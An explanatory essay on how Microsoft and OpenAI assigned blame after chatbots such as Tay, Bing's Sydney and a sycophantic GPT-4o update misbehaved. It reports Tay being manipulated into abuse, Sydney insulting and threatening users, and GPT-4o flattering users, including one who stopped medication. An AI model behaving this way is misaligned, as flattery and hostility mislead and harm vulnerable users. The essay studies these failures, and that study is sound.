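# How blame was assigned when misbehaving chatbots were withdrawn, rolled back or replaced

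## What can be blamed when a chatbot misbehaves

Public chatbots from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI occasionally insult users, praise harmful plans or produce racist text in full view. The company then usually changes or withdraws the chatbot and publishes an account of what went wrong. In it, the company may blame the software, the people who used it, an employee or its own procedures. The choice affects more than the company's reputation, because fixing the wrong part leaves the original fault in place.

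The best-known cases run from 2016 to 2026:

- March 2016: Microsoft takes Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, offline.
- February 2023: Microsoft restricts its new Bing chatbot, which had called itself Sydney.
- April 2025: OpenAI undoes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT.
- May 2025 into 2026: xAI changes its chatbot Grok after several separate episodes.
- August 2025: OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users ask for the old model back.
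- 2026: developers withhold or pause several models on safety grounds.

A public statement is the most common response to failures of AI systems in general, but companies explicitly acknowledge a failure much less often. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, analysed 1,060 incidents from a public repository and found a statement from the party responsible for the harm in 51 per cent of them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found responses to only 48 of 962 incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions. Xiao and colleagues counted any public comment, including a flat denial, while the database's editors look for a direct acknowledgement of the incident. The editors also began tagging responses only in 2023.

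### The layers of a chatbot

A user sees one speaker. Behind it is a stack of parts, and the company can change many of them separately.

The model is a network of numerical settings, or weights, that takes in text and calculates which word or piece of a word should come next. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on example answers and scores that push it towards useful replies. Each trained set of weights is a version. A company may release several versions under one name, so two people who used "the same" model in different months may have used different weights.

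The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's message. The developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. The software around the model includes filters that block some replies, stored facts about the user, search tools, and sometimes a router that sends different questions to different models. Users interact with all of these parts together as a product, such as ChatGPT. More than one company can be involved in a product. The AI Incident Database distinguishes the developer, who produces the system, from the deployer, who is responsible for it once it is in use. An airline with a chatbot on its website may be the deployer of a model that another firm trained.

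The persona, or the character a chatbot presents, is harder to locate within the system. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a view on which later training and the system prompt together shape an assistant character, and the model works by predicting how that character would behave. A developer can quickly delete a character written into the system prompt, but a character that training has put into the weights remains. Beckmann and Butlin point to experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which further training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, pushes a model into a broadly malicious character in conversations unrelated to code. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that the same character can occur in different systems and that one system can persist through a change of character. Retiring a persona's name therefore does not show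 that the behaviour has stopped.

The three usual actions affect different layers. A withdrawal takes the product out of public use but need not alter the model, which the company can keep and use again. A rollback returns one layer, usually the weights or the system prompt, to its state before an update, so any faults that predate the update remain. A replacement gives users a different model, often with a new system prompt, persona and filters at the same time. If the misconduct then stops, an outsider cannot easily tell which change stopped it.

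Philosophers disagree about what a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates include something similar, the model as it runs in a single conversation, which on their account ends if the product switches models halfway through. The dispute bears on blame because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, people hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. On either of these views, whatever insulted a user belonged to that one conversation, so retiring the model afterwards would make little sense as a punishment for it.

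### Cause, moral blame and liability

"Who is to blame?" can ask for a cause, for a wrongdoer or for someone who has to pay.

Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail on a hill and the van rolls into a garden wall. The cause is a worn brake pipe. The delivery firm's mechanic, who signed the inspection sheet without looking at the brakes, is morally to blame. The wall's owner claims the money from the firm, because in many legal systems employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The firm owes the cost of the wall even if its directors behaved well throughout. All three answers are correct at once.

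Statements about misbehaving chatbots often give only a cause. "An update caused the behaviour", for example, leaves open whether anyone should have noticed the problem. Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, observes that people can blame a business for acts it encouraged, facilitated or permitted, as well as for those it performed. A technical cause therefore does not clear the company that released the technology.

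In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, a blog post about Tay, Bryson argues that a chatbot should not be held morally responsible for what it does. She accepts that a bot is an agent, since it changes the world around it, but she defines moral agency as responsibility for that change, which only a tiny share of agents have. Chemical agents never have it, and two-year-old children have it only in limited circumstances. She thinks societies could make machines morally responsible but should not, because keeping responsibility with people and companies is better for human society and for any future AI that might suffer from its unequal relationship with its makers. On this view, a bot can cause harm without being morally to blame for it.

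Liability also affects what companies are willing to write. Benoit notes that an apology may invite lawsuits, so lawyers may advise a firm against some responses. Because a company may omit an admission of fault out of legal caution, the omission is weak evidence of what its managers believe.

### What each blame target implies for the remedy

Each candidate for the fault calls for a different repair:

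- A version. If one update brought in the fault, restoring the earlier version may suffice. Outsiders can partly check this, since the behaviour should be missing before the update and missing again after the rollback.
- The model and the training that produced it. A rollback may not help, because the earlier versions came out of the same process. A successor made the same way may share the fault. The developer has to change the training data or the scoring of answers.
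- A component, such as the system prompt or a filter. The developer can edit it and leave the model alone, though a new instruction may only suppress a tendency that the weights still contain.
- The persona. Retiring it works if the character existed only in the system prompt.
- The users. The remedy then consists of bans, shorter conversations or defences against deliberate manipulation, and the company need not concede any fault in its product.
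- An employee. Discipline may follow, along with limits on who can alter the system.
- The company. Here the remedy is better testing, tighter supervision or compensation, and no change of software is enough by itself.

In one harmless case, a fault passed through several of these layers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. Early evidence pointed to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then traced the habit to a reward, which is a score used in training, in this case to encourage the Nerdy style. The reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit had also spread to replies without the persona, and OpenAI thinks that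 reusing the model's own answers as training material helps such a habit to spread.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had the persona, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The company removed the reward, filtered the training data and, for GPT-5.5 in its coding product Codex, added an instruction against goblins to the prompt. If OpenAI had only retired the persona, the problem would have seemed fixed until GPT-5.5 arrived. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and the fault was an easy one to be candid about.

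Blaming users raises the separate question of whether a chatbot is more like a tool or a finished work. Alex Champandard, a colleague of Bryson's in AI, had objected that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to talk to. She allows that if Tay had been a kit for building bots and 4 per cent of people had built abusive ones, those people might deserve the condemnation, though there would still be talk of regulating the kit. Current chatbots fit her distinction less neatly because users can write their own instructions. Loi remarks that Anthropic's chatbot Claude can respond in markedly untypical ways when instructed to. It seems reasonable to blame the company more when the user needed less effort to get the bad reply.

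Blaming an employee rarely clears the company either. Exxon tried to shift the blame for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to the tanker's captain. Benoit argues that even if the captain was at fault, Exxon should share responsibility because it hired him and gave him the command. Similarly, an engineer can alter a system prompt only because someone gave them access.

Companies repair or retire systems far less often than they comment on them. Xiao and colleagues found design changes in 11 per cent of their incidents, removal of content or recall of a product in another 11 per cent, and permanent or long-term discontinuation in 4 per cent. These figures are rough, because a language model coded most of the incidents, with 87 per cent accuracy on actions when checked against human coders, and because press reports miss changes that companies make quietly. The distinction between removal and redesign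 is still useful, because removal can stop a harm at once but leaves the underlying design as it was. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect that similar harms may recur, and they add that companies sometimes bring back discontinued functions in modified form.

### How companies respond

Research on crisis communication, the study of what organisations say when accused of something, provides terms for sorting these statements. In Benoit's scheme, an accusation threatens a company's image only if the audience thinks that the company was responsible and that the act was offensive. With each response, the company tries to change one of those beliefs or asks for forgiveness.

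In a denial, the company says that the event did not happen, that the company did not do it, or that it harmed nobody. Benoit also counts it as denial when a company accepts that the event happened but blames someone else. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which answered a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system by publishing vehicle logs that suggested driver error. In an excuse, which Benoit calls evasion of responsibility, the company admits the act but cites provocation, accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control, for example by saying "We could not have foreseen this." In a full apology, as Benoit defines it, the company confesses and asks forgiveness. A company can also promise corrective action, which means repairing the damage or preventing a repetition, without admitting anything. Companies may also play down the harm or compensate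 the victims, and one statement often combines several responses.

Denial can look successful for a while. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, argue that researchers should judge it by what happens to a firm's reputation if the firm is later found responsible. With AI, that finding may take a long time. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and how the companies responded, and identified an emerging strategy that exploits uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, describe this "mirroring" as a denial that blames the public for misusing the technology.

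Chatbots also produce apologies. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the research, reports that systems that blame themselves mostly regain trust better than systems that blame something else. But a chatbot's "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" is model output, so it isn't evidence that the company accepts fault.

### An invented statement, taken apart

The following statement is invented, as are the company and its chatbot, Pip:

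> On Monday Pip sent insulting replies to some users. An engineer had changed Pip's instructions without the usual review, and a few users then exploited the change. We are sorry for the distress this caused. We have restored the earlier instructions, and two people must now approve any change. Next month everyone will move to Pip 2, our safest model yet.

| Words | Causal target | Admission of fault | Remedy |
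|---|---|---|---|
| "changed Pip's instructions" | System prompt | None | None yet |
| "An engineer … without the usual review" | Employee | Fault placed on the engineer | None yet |
| "a few users then exploited the change" | Users | Blame shifted | None |
| "sorry for the distress" | None | Regret for the effect only | None |
| "restored the earlier instructions" | System prompt | None | Rollback |
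| "two people must now approve any change" | Company procedure, by implication | Implied at most | Corrective action |
| "everyone will move to Pip 2" | None given | None | Replacement |

In its apology, the company names a component, an employee and some users as causes, but never itself. Yet one of its remedies, the new approval rule, makes sense only if the old procedure let one person act alone, and the company was responsible for that procedure. The company could have admitted fault by writing "We should not have given one person that power", but the apology it wrote is compatible with its having done nothing wrong.

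If the system prompt caused the insults, the introduction of Pip 2 is hard to explain, because restoring the old prompt has already dealt with them and the company has described no fault that a new model would fix. If the old model did have a tendency to insult people, and the changed prompt only exposed it, the important questions are how the company trained Pip 2 and whether anyone has tested it with the bad prompt. A user with a legal claim might still bring it against the company, even if everything said about the engineer is true.

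## How Microsoft explained Tay and Sydney

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter and put most of the blame on users who had attacked it. In 2023 it kept the new Bing running but limited the length of conversations, explaining that long ones confused the model.

### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. Anyone on Twitter could message it, and it replied publicly in the style of a good-natured young American woman. Microsoft expected it to learn from the people it talked to. Within hours it was copying abusive messages and then composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus, 2023) gives a timeline in which Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours. The account signed off with a tweet about needing sleep.

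Microsoft first commented on Tay in emails to reporters. In one, which Snopes (2016) quoted, it called Tay a machine learning project and described its bad replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it", meaning that Tay had picked up what people fed it. In another, sent to eWeek on Thursday 24 March, a spokesperson went further and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft did not fault itself in either passage.

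### What Peter Lee apologised for

On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer answer, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), on the company's blog. He opened by saying that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay". He was apologising for the tweets themselves, not just expressing regret that people were upset. But he added that the tweets did not represent what the company stood for, "nor how we designed Tay".

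The remark about design is hard to accept as it stands. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that Microsoft discovered a user could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. Whether engineers added that function on purpose or overlooked it, Microsoft released a bot that would do this for a stranger who asked.

Lee called the incident a "coordinated attack" and said his team was working on the vulnerability it had exposed. These terms come from computer security, and they imply that the users were at fault and that Microsoft had one weak point to fix. Some users clearly did set out to make Tay post vile things. But if "repeat after me" was enough to do it, they hardly needed to coordinate, since anyone who saw the trick work could try it. The trick also explains only the tweets that Tay copied. If eWeek is right that Tay went on to generate abuse of its own, that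 abuse came from its model or from what it had learned during the day, and blocking "repeat after me" would not have stopped it.

Lee came closest to admitting fault with the phrase "critical oversight". He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had missed this specific one, and added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Although he called the responsibility "full", he accepted it only for a failure of foresight, not for the decision to let a bot learn in public from anyone who wrote to it or for the hours in which the tweets continued.

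Even so, Lee implicitly conceded that someone at Microsoft could have foreseen the attack, because he treated the failure to foresee it as the fault. In Benoit's scheme, "We could not have foreseen this" would have been an excuse.

Lee also brought up XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. According to Santa Clara University's ethics blog, millions of young people there used it, and many told it that they loved it. Its success suggested that a chatbot of this kind could work and that Tay had met an unusually hostile public. Motherboard was unimpressed, and took the comparison as Lee's attempt to explain how Microsoft had missed that Twitter was often a hub for abuse. The comparison can also be used against Microsoft, which chose to release Tay on Twitter. If much the same kind of bot does well in one place and badly in another, the choice of place matters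 a great deal.

Lee wrote that Microsoft would look to bring Tay back only once the company was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles". This condition concerns Microsoft's ability to predict bad users, and includes no requirements for what Tay itself would have to do, or refuse to do, before a second release. Microsoft alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

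Two academics who wrote about the apology reached opposite verdicts. Bryson, who wants companies rather than bots to answer for what bots do, was "very happy to support Microsoft" because it had owned its mistake. She contrasted it with Tony Veale, who makes Twitter bots and had insisted at a recent symposium that anyone who held him responsible for their output did not understand agency. Lee's post looked like leadership by comparison. But she also wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the established state of the art was already of a higher standard. That makes the oversight more serious than Lee's post suggested when it described a well-prepared company that had missed one thing.

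The philosopher David Gunkel found the apology "unsatisfying". In a radio commentary for Northern Public Radio, *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?*, he said that Microsoft had first blamed the victim, meaning the public, and had then taken responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome, leaving Tay at fault for the hate speech itself. He compared the company to a parent who apologises for a daughter's behaviour and puts her in a time-out. He was more worried that people had begun to accept "the computer did it" as an explanation. Researchers have since been able to check this claim about the public by coding news stories and tweets about Tay.

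Gunkel is right that Lee accepted little responsibility, but his claim that Microsoft blamed Tay is less well supported. Lee did write of "tweets from Tay", as though the bot were their author, but he treated the attackers as the wrongdoers and Tay as their target. Gunkel also disagrees with Bryson less than it seems, and a reader could accept both views. Bryson asked who comes forward to answer for a bot, as Microsoft did, while Gunkel asked what exactly the company answered for.

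### The reappearance on 30 March, and Zo

Five days after Lee's post, Tay was tweeting again. Fortune (2016) reports that the account posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, partly in reply to itself, and flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Then the tweets stopped and the profile became private.

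Accounts differ on how Tay came back to Twitter. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Tay returns to Twitter to reveal she's all about that kush* (2016) reported that Microsoft had brought Tay back. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter placed the return after engineers had managed to stop the racist and sexist remarks, which makes it read like a relaunch after repairs. HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* (2016) included data scientist Russell Thomas's suspicion that somebody had hacked the account. Microsoft itself said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay briefly during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*.

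An accident is the most likely of the three explanations, though Microsoft is the only source for it. Microsoft had just promised to wait until it was confident, so it would have had little reason to restart the bot without an announcement. A bot stuck replying to itself also looks more like a test made public by mistake than a finished product. This explanation shifted the blame from attackers to whoever had connected a test to a public account, though Microsoft did not name or criticise anyone.

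Tay did not return after that. In December 2016 Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik, and it steered conversations away from politics and religion. These changes make it difficult to say what Microsoft had fixed. A bot that declines to discuss politics may still have learned bad behavior, and an offensive reply in a private chat reaches one person, while a tweet could reach thousands.

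### Sydney and the long conversations

Microsoft opened the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot attached, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) said in its launch post that it was putting the product into the real world "to get the critical feedback required to improve our models". Conversations with the chatbot were soon on front pages. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes two of them. The chatbot repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In the other conversation, it called itself Sydney, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him, and said that he did not really love his wife.

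Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published about a week after the launch, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft gave two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes adopted users' tone. The company added that this required "a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

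"Confuse" is a loose word for a fairly mechanical process. For each reply, the software gives the chat model the text of the conversation so far, and the model works out how that text should continue. After an hour of argument or flirtation, most of the text is argument or flirtation, including the model's own earlier replies, so more of the same becomes a likely continuation. The developer's instructions are still there, but they are now a small part of a long document. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the episode with Roose, who at one point asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice, then went back to telling him that it wanted to love him.

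On 17 February, in a second post under the heading *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After each session the user had to clear the conversation and start again, "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft expected few people to mind, since the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

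The cap changed how people could use the model, but it did not replace the model or undo an update. If Microsoft had lifted the cap the next morning, the same weights could have produced the same sort of reply. Willison, a programmer who followed the episode on his blog, also noticed aggressive new filters that cut Bing off when a user encouraged it to talk about its opinions or feelings. In *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), a report carried by The Star, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft had "updated the service several times". The cap may therefore not fully explain the calmer replies that followed.

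Microsoft's turn limits give another reason to doubt that length was the whole explanation. The company had placed the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, yet it stopped everyone at 5. It may have been cautious, or its engineers may have seen problems start earlier. Within days it raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and the daily limit reached 100 by 24 February. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that on 1 June Microsoft allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day. That was twice the length at which Microsoft had first said problems began, so either the company had changed something besides the length or it had decided to accept the risk.

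In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, published a few days after the cap, Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at the company, repeated that long sessions confused the model. But he also said that Microsoft was expanding the caps "as we improve the grounding and tone of the model". Grounding means supplying the model with search results to base its answers on. The need to improve the model's tone suggests that part of the fault lay in the model and that long conversations exposed it.

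Ribas's post also describes how OpenAI shared its next GPT model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and how Microsoft combined it with Bing's search index in a system called Prometheus. "The underlying chat model" was therefore largely another company's work. Microsoft could have blamed OpenAI, but did not do so in these posts. It had praised the model as "game-changing" and had invested billions in OpenAI, so a quarrel would have been awkward.

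Microsoft treated users more gently than it had in 2016, when it cast the people who pushed Tay as attackers. It wrote that Bing could be "provoked", which attributes some of the behavior to the user, but in the same post it thanked people for testing the limits of the service and mentioned two-hour sessions with apparent approval. It treated these users as testers and said that it needed them.

Microsoft defended the release on the same grounds. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company did not regret the launch, because laboratory tests can find only so much. He called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. Most of those testers presumably asked a few questions and left, so comparing the bad conversations with the total number of testers understates how often long, personal conversations went wrong. Arvind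 Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted in the same NPR report that no company can anticipate every interaction without losing ground to its rivals, but he still thought it "very clear" that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people.

Microsoft repeated the argument when it raised the cap. Although Microsoft had already run an open test, the Bing team wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that the purpose of an open test was to find them.

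### An old codename and an early complaint

When reporters asked about Sydney, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "an old codename" for a chat feature that ran on earlier models and that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) treats this as confirmation that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft's description places Sydney in the past, yet in transcripts from February 2023 the new Bing called itself Sydney. The persona, or at least its name, had evidently carried over to the new model.

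In the same week people found a thread on Microsoft's own support forum, dated 23 November 2022. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft declined to comment on the exchange. The date makes Gupta's account more credible. Willison (2023) pointed out that she posted a week before ChatGPT came out, so she could not have modelled the replies on the news reports of February, which they closely resembled.

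According to Semafor, another user in the thread wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The Microsoft customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing at all. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, said in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's review seemed to have missed some cases.

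Parakhin's defence and the spokesperson's conflict. If the Sydney tested in India was essentially the same chatbot, a quiet year there would have been some evidence that it was safe, but Gupta's complaint would also have been a warning about the product Microsoft went on to launch. If it ran on earlier models, both the quiet year and the complaint are weaker evidence about that product. Gupta may have been talking to either, since OpenAI had handed over its new model some months before she wrote. If she was talking to an older model, the hostility was not limited to the one that Microsoft later said long sessions had confused, and the cause might lie in something the two shared, perhaps the instructions or the training that gave Sydney its character.

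Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, asked whether "the Responsible AI Company" had known in November and gone ahead anyway. The thread shows only that a complaint reached the company's website and that a representative read it without understanding it, not that the executives who approved the launch knew about it. Semafor's writer thought the executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but less so for overlooking chatbots' general tendency to go wrong when provoked, given what had happened to Tay. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had himself said that after Tay the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes.

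Scott also told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may well be right, since the complaint from India came from an ordinary user of a public test. But the complaint also weakens the case for releasing products to learn from them, because the test had apparently revealed the problem and nobody who could act on it had noticed.

### Users who wanted Sydney back

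Many users complained about the limits Microsoft placed on Bing rather than the chatbot's misconduct. PiunikaWeb (2023) describes a #FreeSydney campaign and a petition asking Microsoft to restore the original chatbot. The newsletter *AI Roundup 003* reported that people on Bing's Reddit forum accused the company of "lobotomizing" the chatbot, and that some were grieving. One user, quoted in Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*, asked the chatbot for a sign that Sydney was still there and added, "We miss you." Bing treated the message as a writing request and produced a blog post on the theme. Gizmodo's headline said, partly in jest, that Microsoft had killed Sydney. Others thought the limits were justified, and PiunikaWeb mentions a report that Bing had threatened to expose a user's personal information.

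These users held Microsoft responsible for taking something away, and they described the loss as somebody's death or injury. Microsoft never discussed it in those terms. The Bing team acknowledged that people wanted longer chats, raised the limits and began to test a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative". These changes addressed complaints about length and style, but not those of people who missed the Sydney character. When Gizmodo asked what had become of Sydney, Microsoft replied only that the name was an old codename and that the company was working on more advanced models.

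The product itself went on. Microsoft later renamed it Copilot, and it was still in use in 2026.

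## How OpenAI explained the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and removed the update a few days later because it flattered users too much. The company published two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May. In the first, it blamed how it had trained the update. In the second, it added that it should not have released the update, since some of its testers had noticed that something was off.

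### The update and the complaints

OpenAI began sending out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes, described "subtle changes to the way it responds". That Friday, someone on X complained that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025).

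Users posted many examples of the model's flattery on social media. Willison's (2025) favourite was a reply that called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have saved a toaster rather than three cows and two cats, and was reassured. In a more serious case, reported by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were testing the chatbot, including one who, according to VentureBeat (2025), was pretending to have paranoid delusions. But the model could respond only to the text, so someone who really was ill would presumably have received a similar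 reply.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he liked some parts of it. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours, and on Tuesday it published its first explanation.

### "We fell short"

In its post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had meant to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's replies. These ratings reflect how a reply felt at the time. Users may learn only weeks later whether the advice was good, and few are likely to go back and change their rating.

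OpenAI admitted, "We fell short and are working on getting it right." It did not blame users, although their ratings had helped push the model towards flattery.

Part of the post makes the fault sound less serious. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default "can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of personalities. This treats flattery as a matter of taste, like the length of replies. But flattery can do harm, as when a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication, and a choice of personalities might just help that person choose a flattering one.

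Willison called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. The artist nearcyan, whom VentureBeat quotes, wanted the company to take more responsibility for its "influence over millions of real people".

### How a reward can teach flattery

On 2 May, OpenAI gave a much fuller account of the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies to a prompt and scoring systems called reward signals rate them. The training software then adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI uses several signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and decides how much each one counts.

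For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An invented example illustrates the kind of arithmetic that can cause trouble. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two replies, a candid one that points out the flaws and a flattering one that mostly skips them.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Reward if only quality counts | Reward at 0.7 quality, 0.3 approval |
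|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The candid reply scores higher on quality alone, 0.8 to 0.6. With the mixed reward, it gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, while the flattering reply gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The flattering reply wins even though quality has more than twice the weight of approval and nobody intended to reward flattery.

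With these scores, the flattering reply wins once approval makes up more than two-sevenths of the reward, or about 29 per cent. At 25 per cent, the candid reply would still win, by 0.700 to 0.675. Even a lead of 0.01 matters because training repeats the comparison over many prompts, and the model learns to flatter if flattery wins most of them by a little.

OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes in the GPT-4o update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It did not publish the reward signals or how much each one counted.

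OpenAI was also less sure of the cause on 2 May than it had been three days earlier. In what it called an early assessment, it said that several changes, including user ratings, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. It could have tested this by training versions of the model with one change removed at a time, but it reported no such test.

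Other people suspected the system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. By his account, the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one warned against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its two posts, though, OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as part of the remedy.

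The training probably mattered more than the system prompt. According to VentureBeat's summary, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt for something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. But OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and began changing the model on Monday, so a user who found ChatGPT calmer on Wednesday could not tell which change was responsible.

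### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new version through fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. Experienced employees also spend time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares two versions, by giving the new one to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and habits.

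The April version did well on the offline evaluations, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while". The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

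OpenAI's explanation went further than Microsoft's apology for Tay, in which Peter Lee took responsibility for failing to foresee a danger. OpenAI admitted that its staff had noticed a sign of the danger and that it had released the update anyway. It also wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", which made it hard to argue later that users had asked for flattery.

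OpenAI conceded only that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals, but the details in its post support a harsher criticism. The tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to do well on those same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass such a test because it flattered users. OpenAI treated the result as a reason to release the update, when it may have been a symptom of the flattery.

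Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". Fortune instead took the episode as a sign that emotional responses are subjective and therefore "tricky to catch". Adler has the better case, because OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

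Willison (2025) took the vibe checks as more evidence that the entire industry "runs on 'vibes'". The checks were right in this case, and OpenAI would have done better to trust them.

### What employees told reporters

Seven months after the update, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a more complicated account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which employees came to call HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

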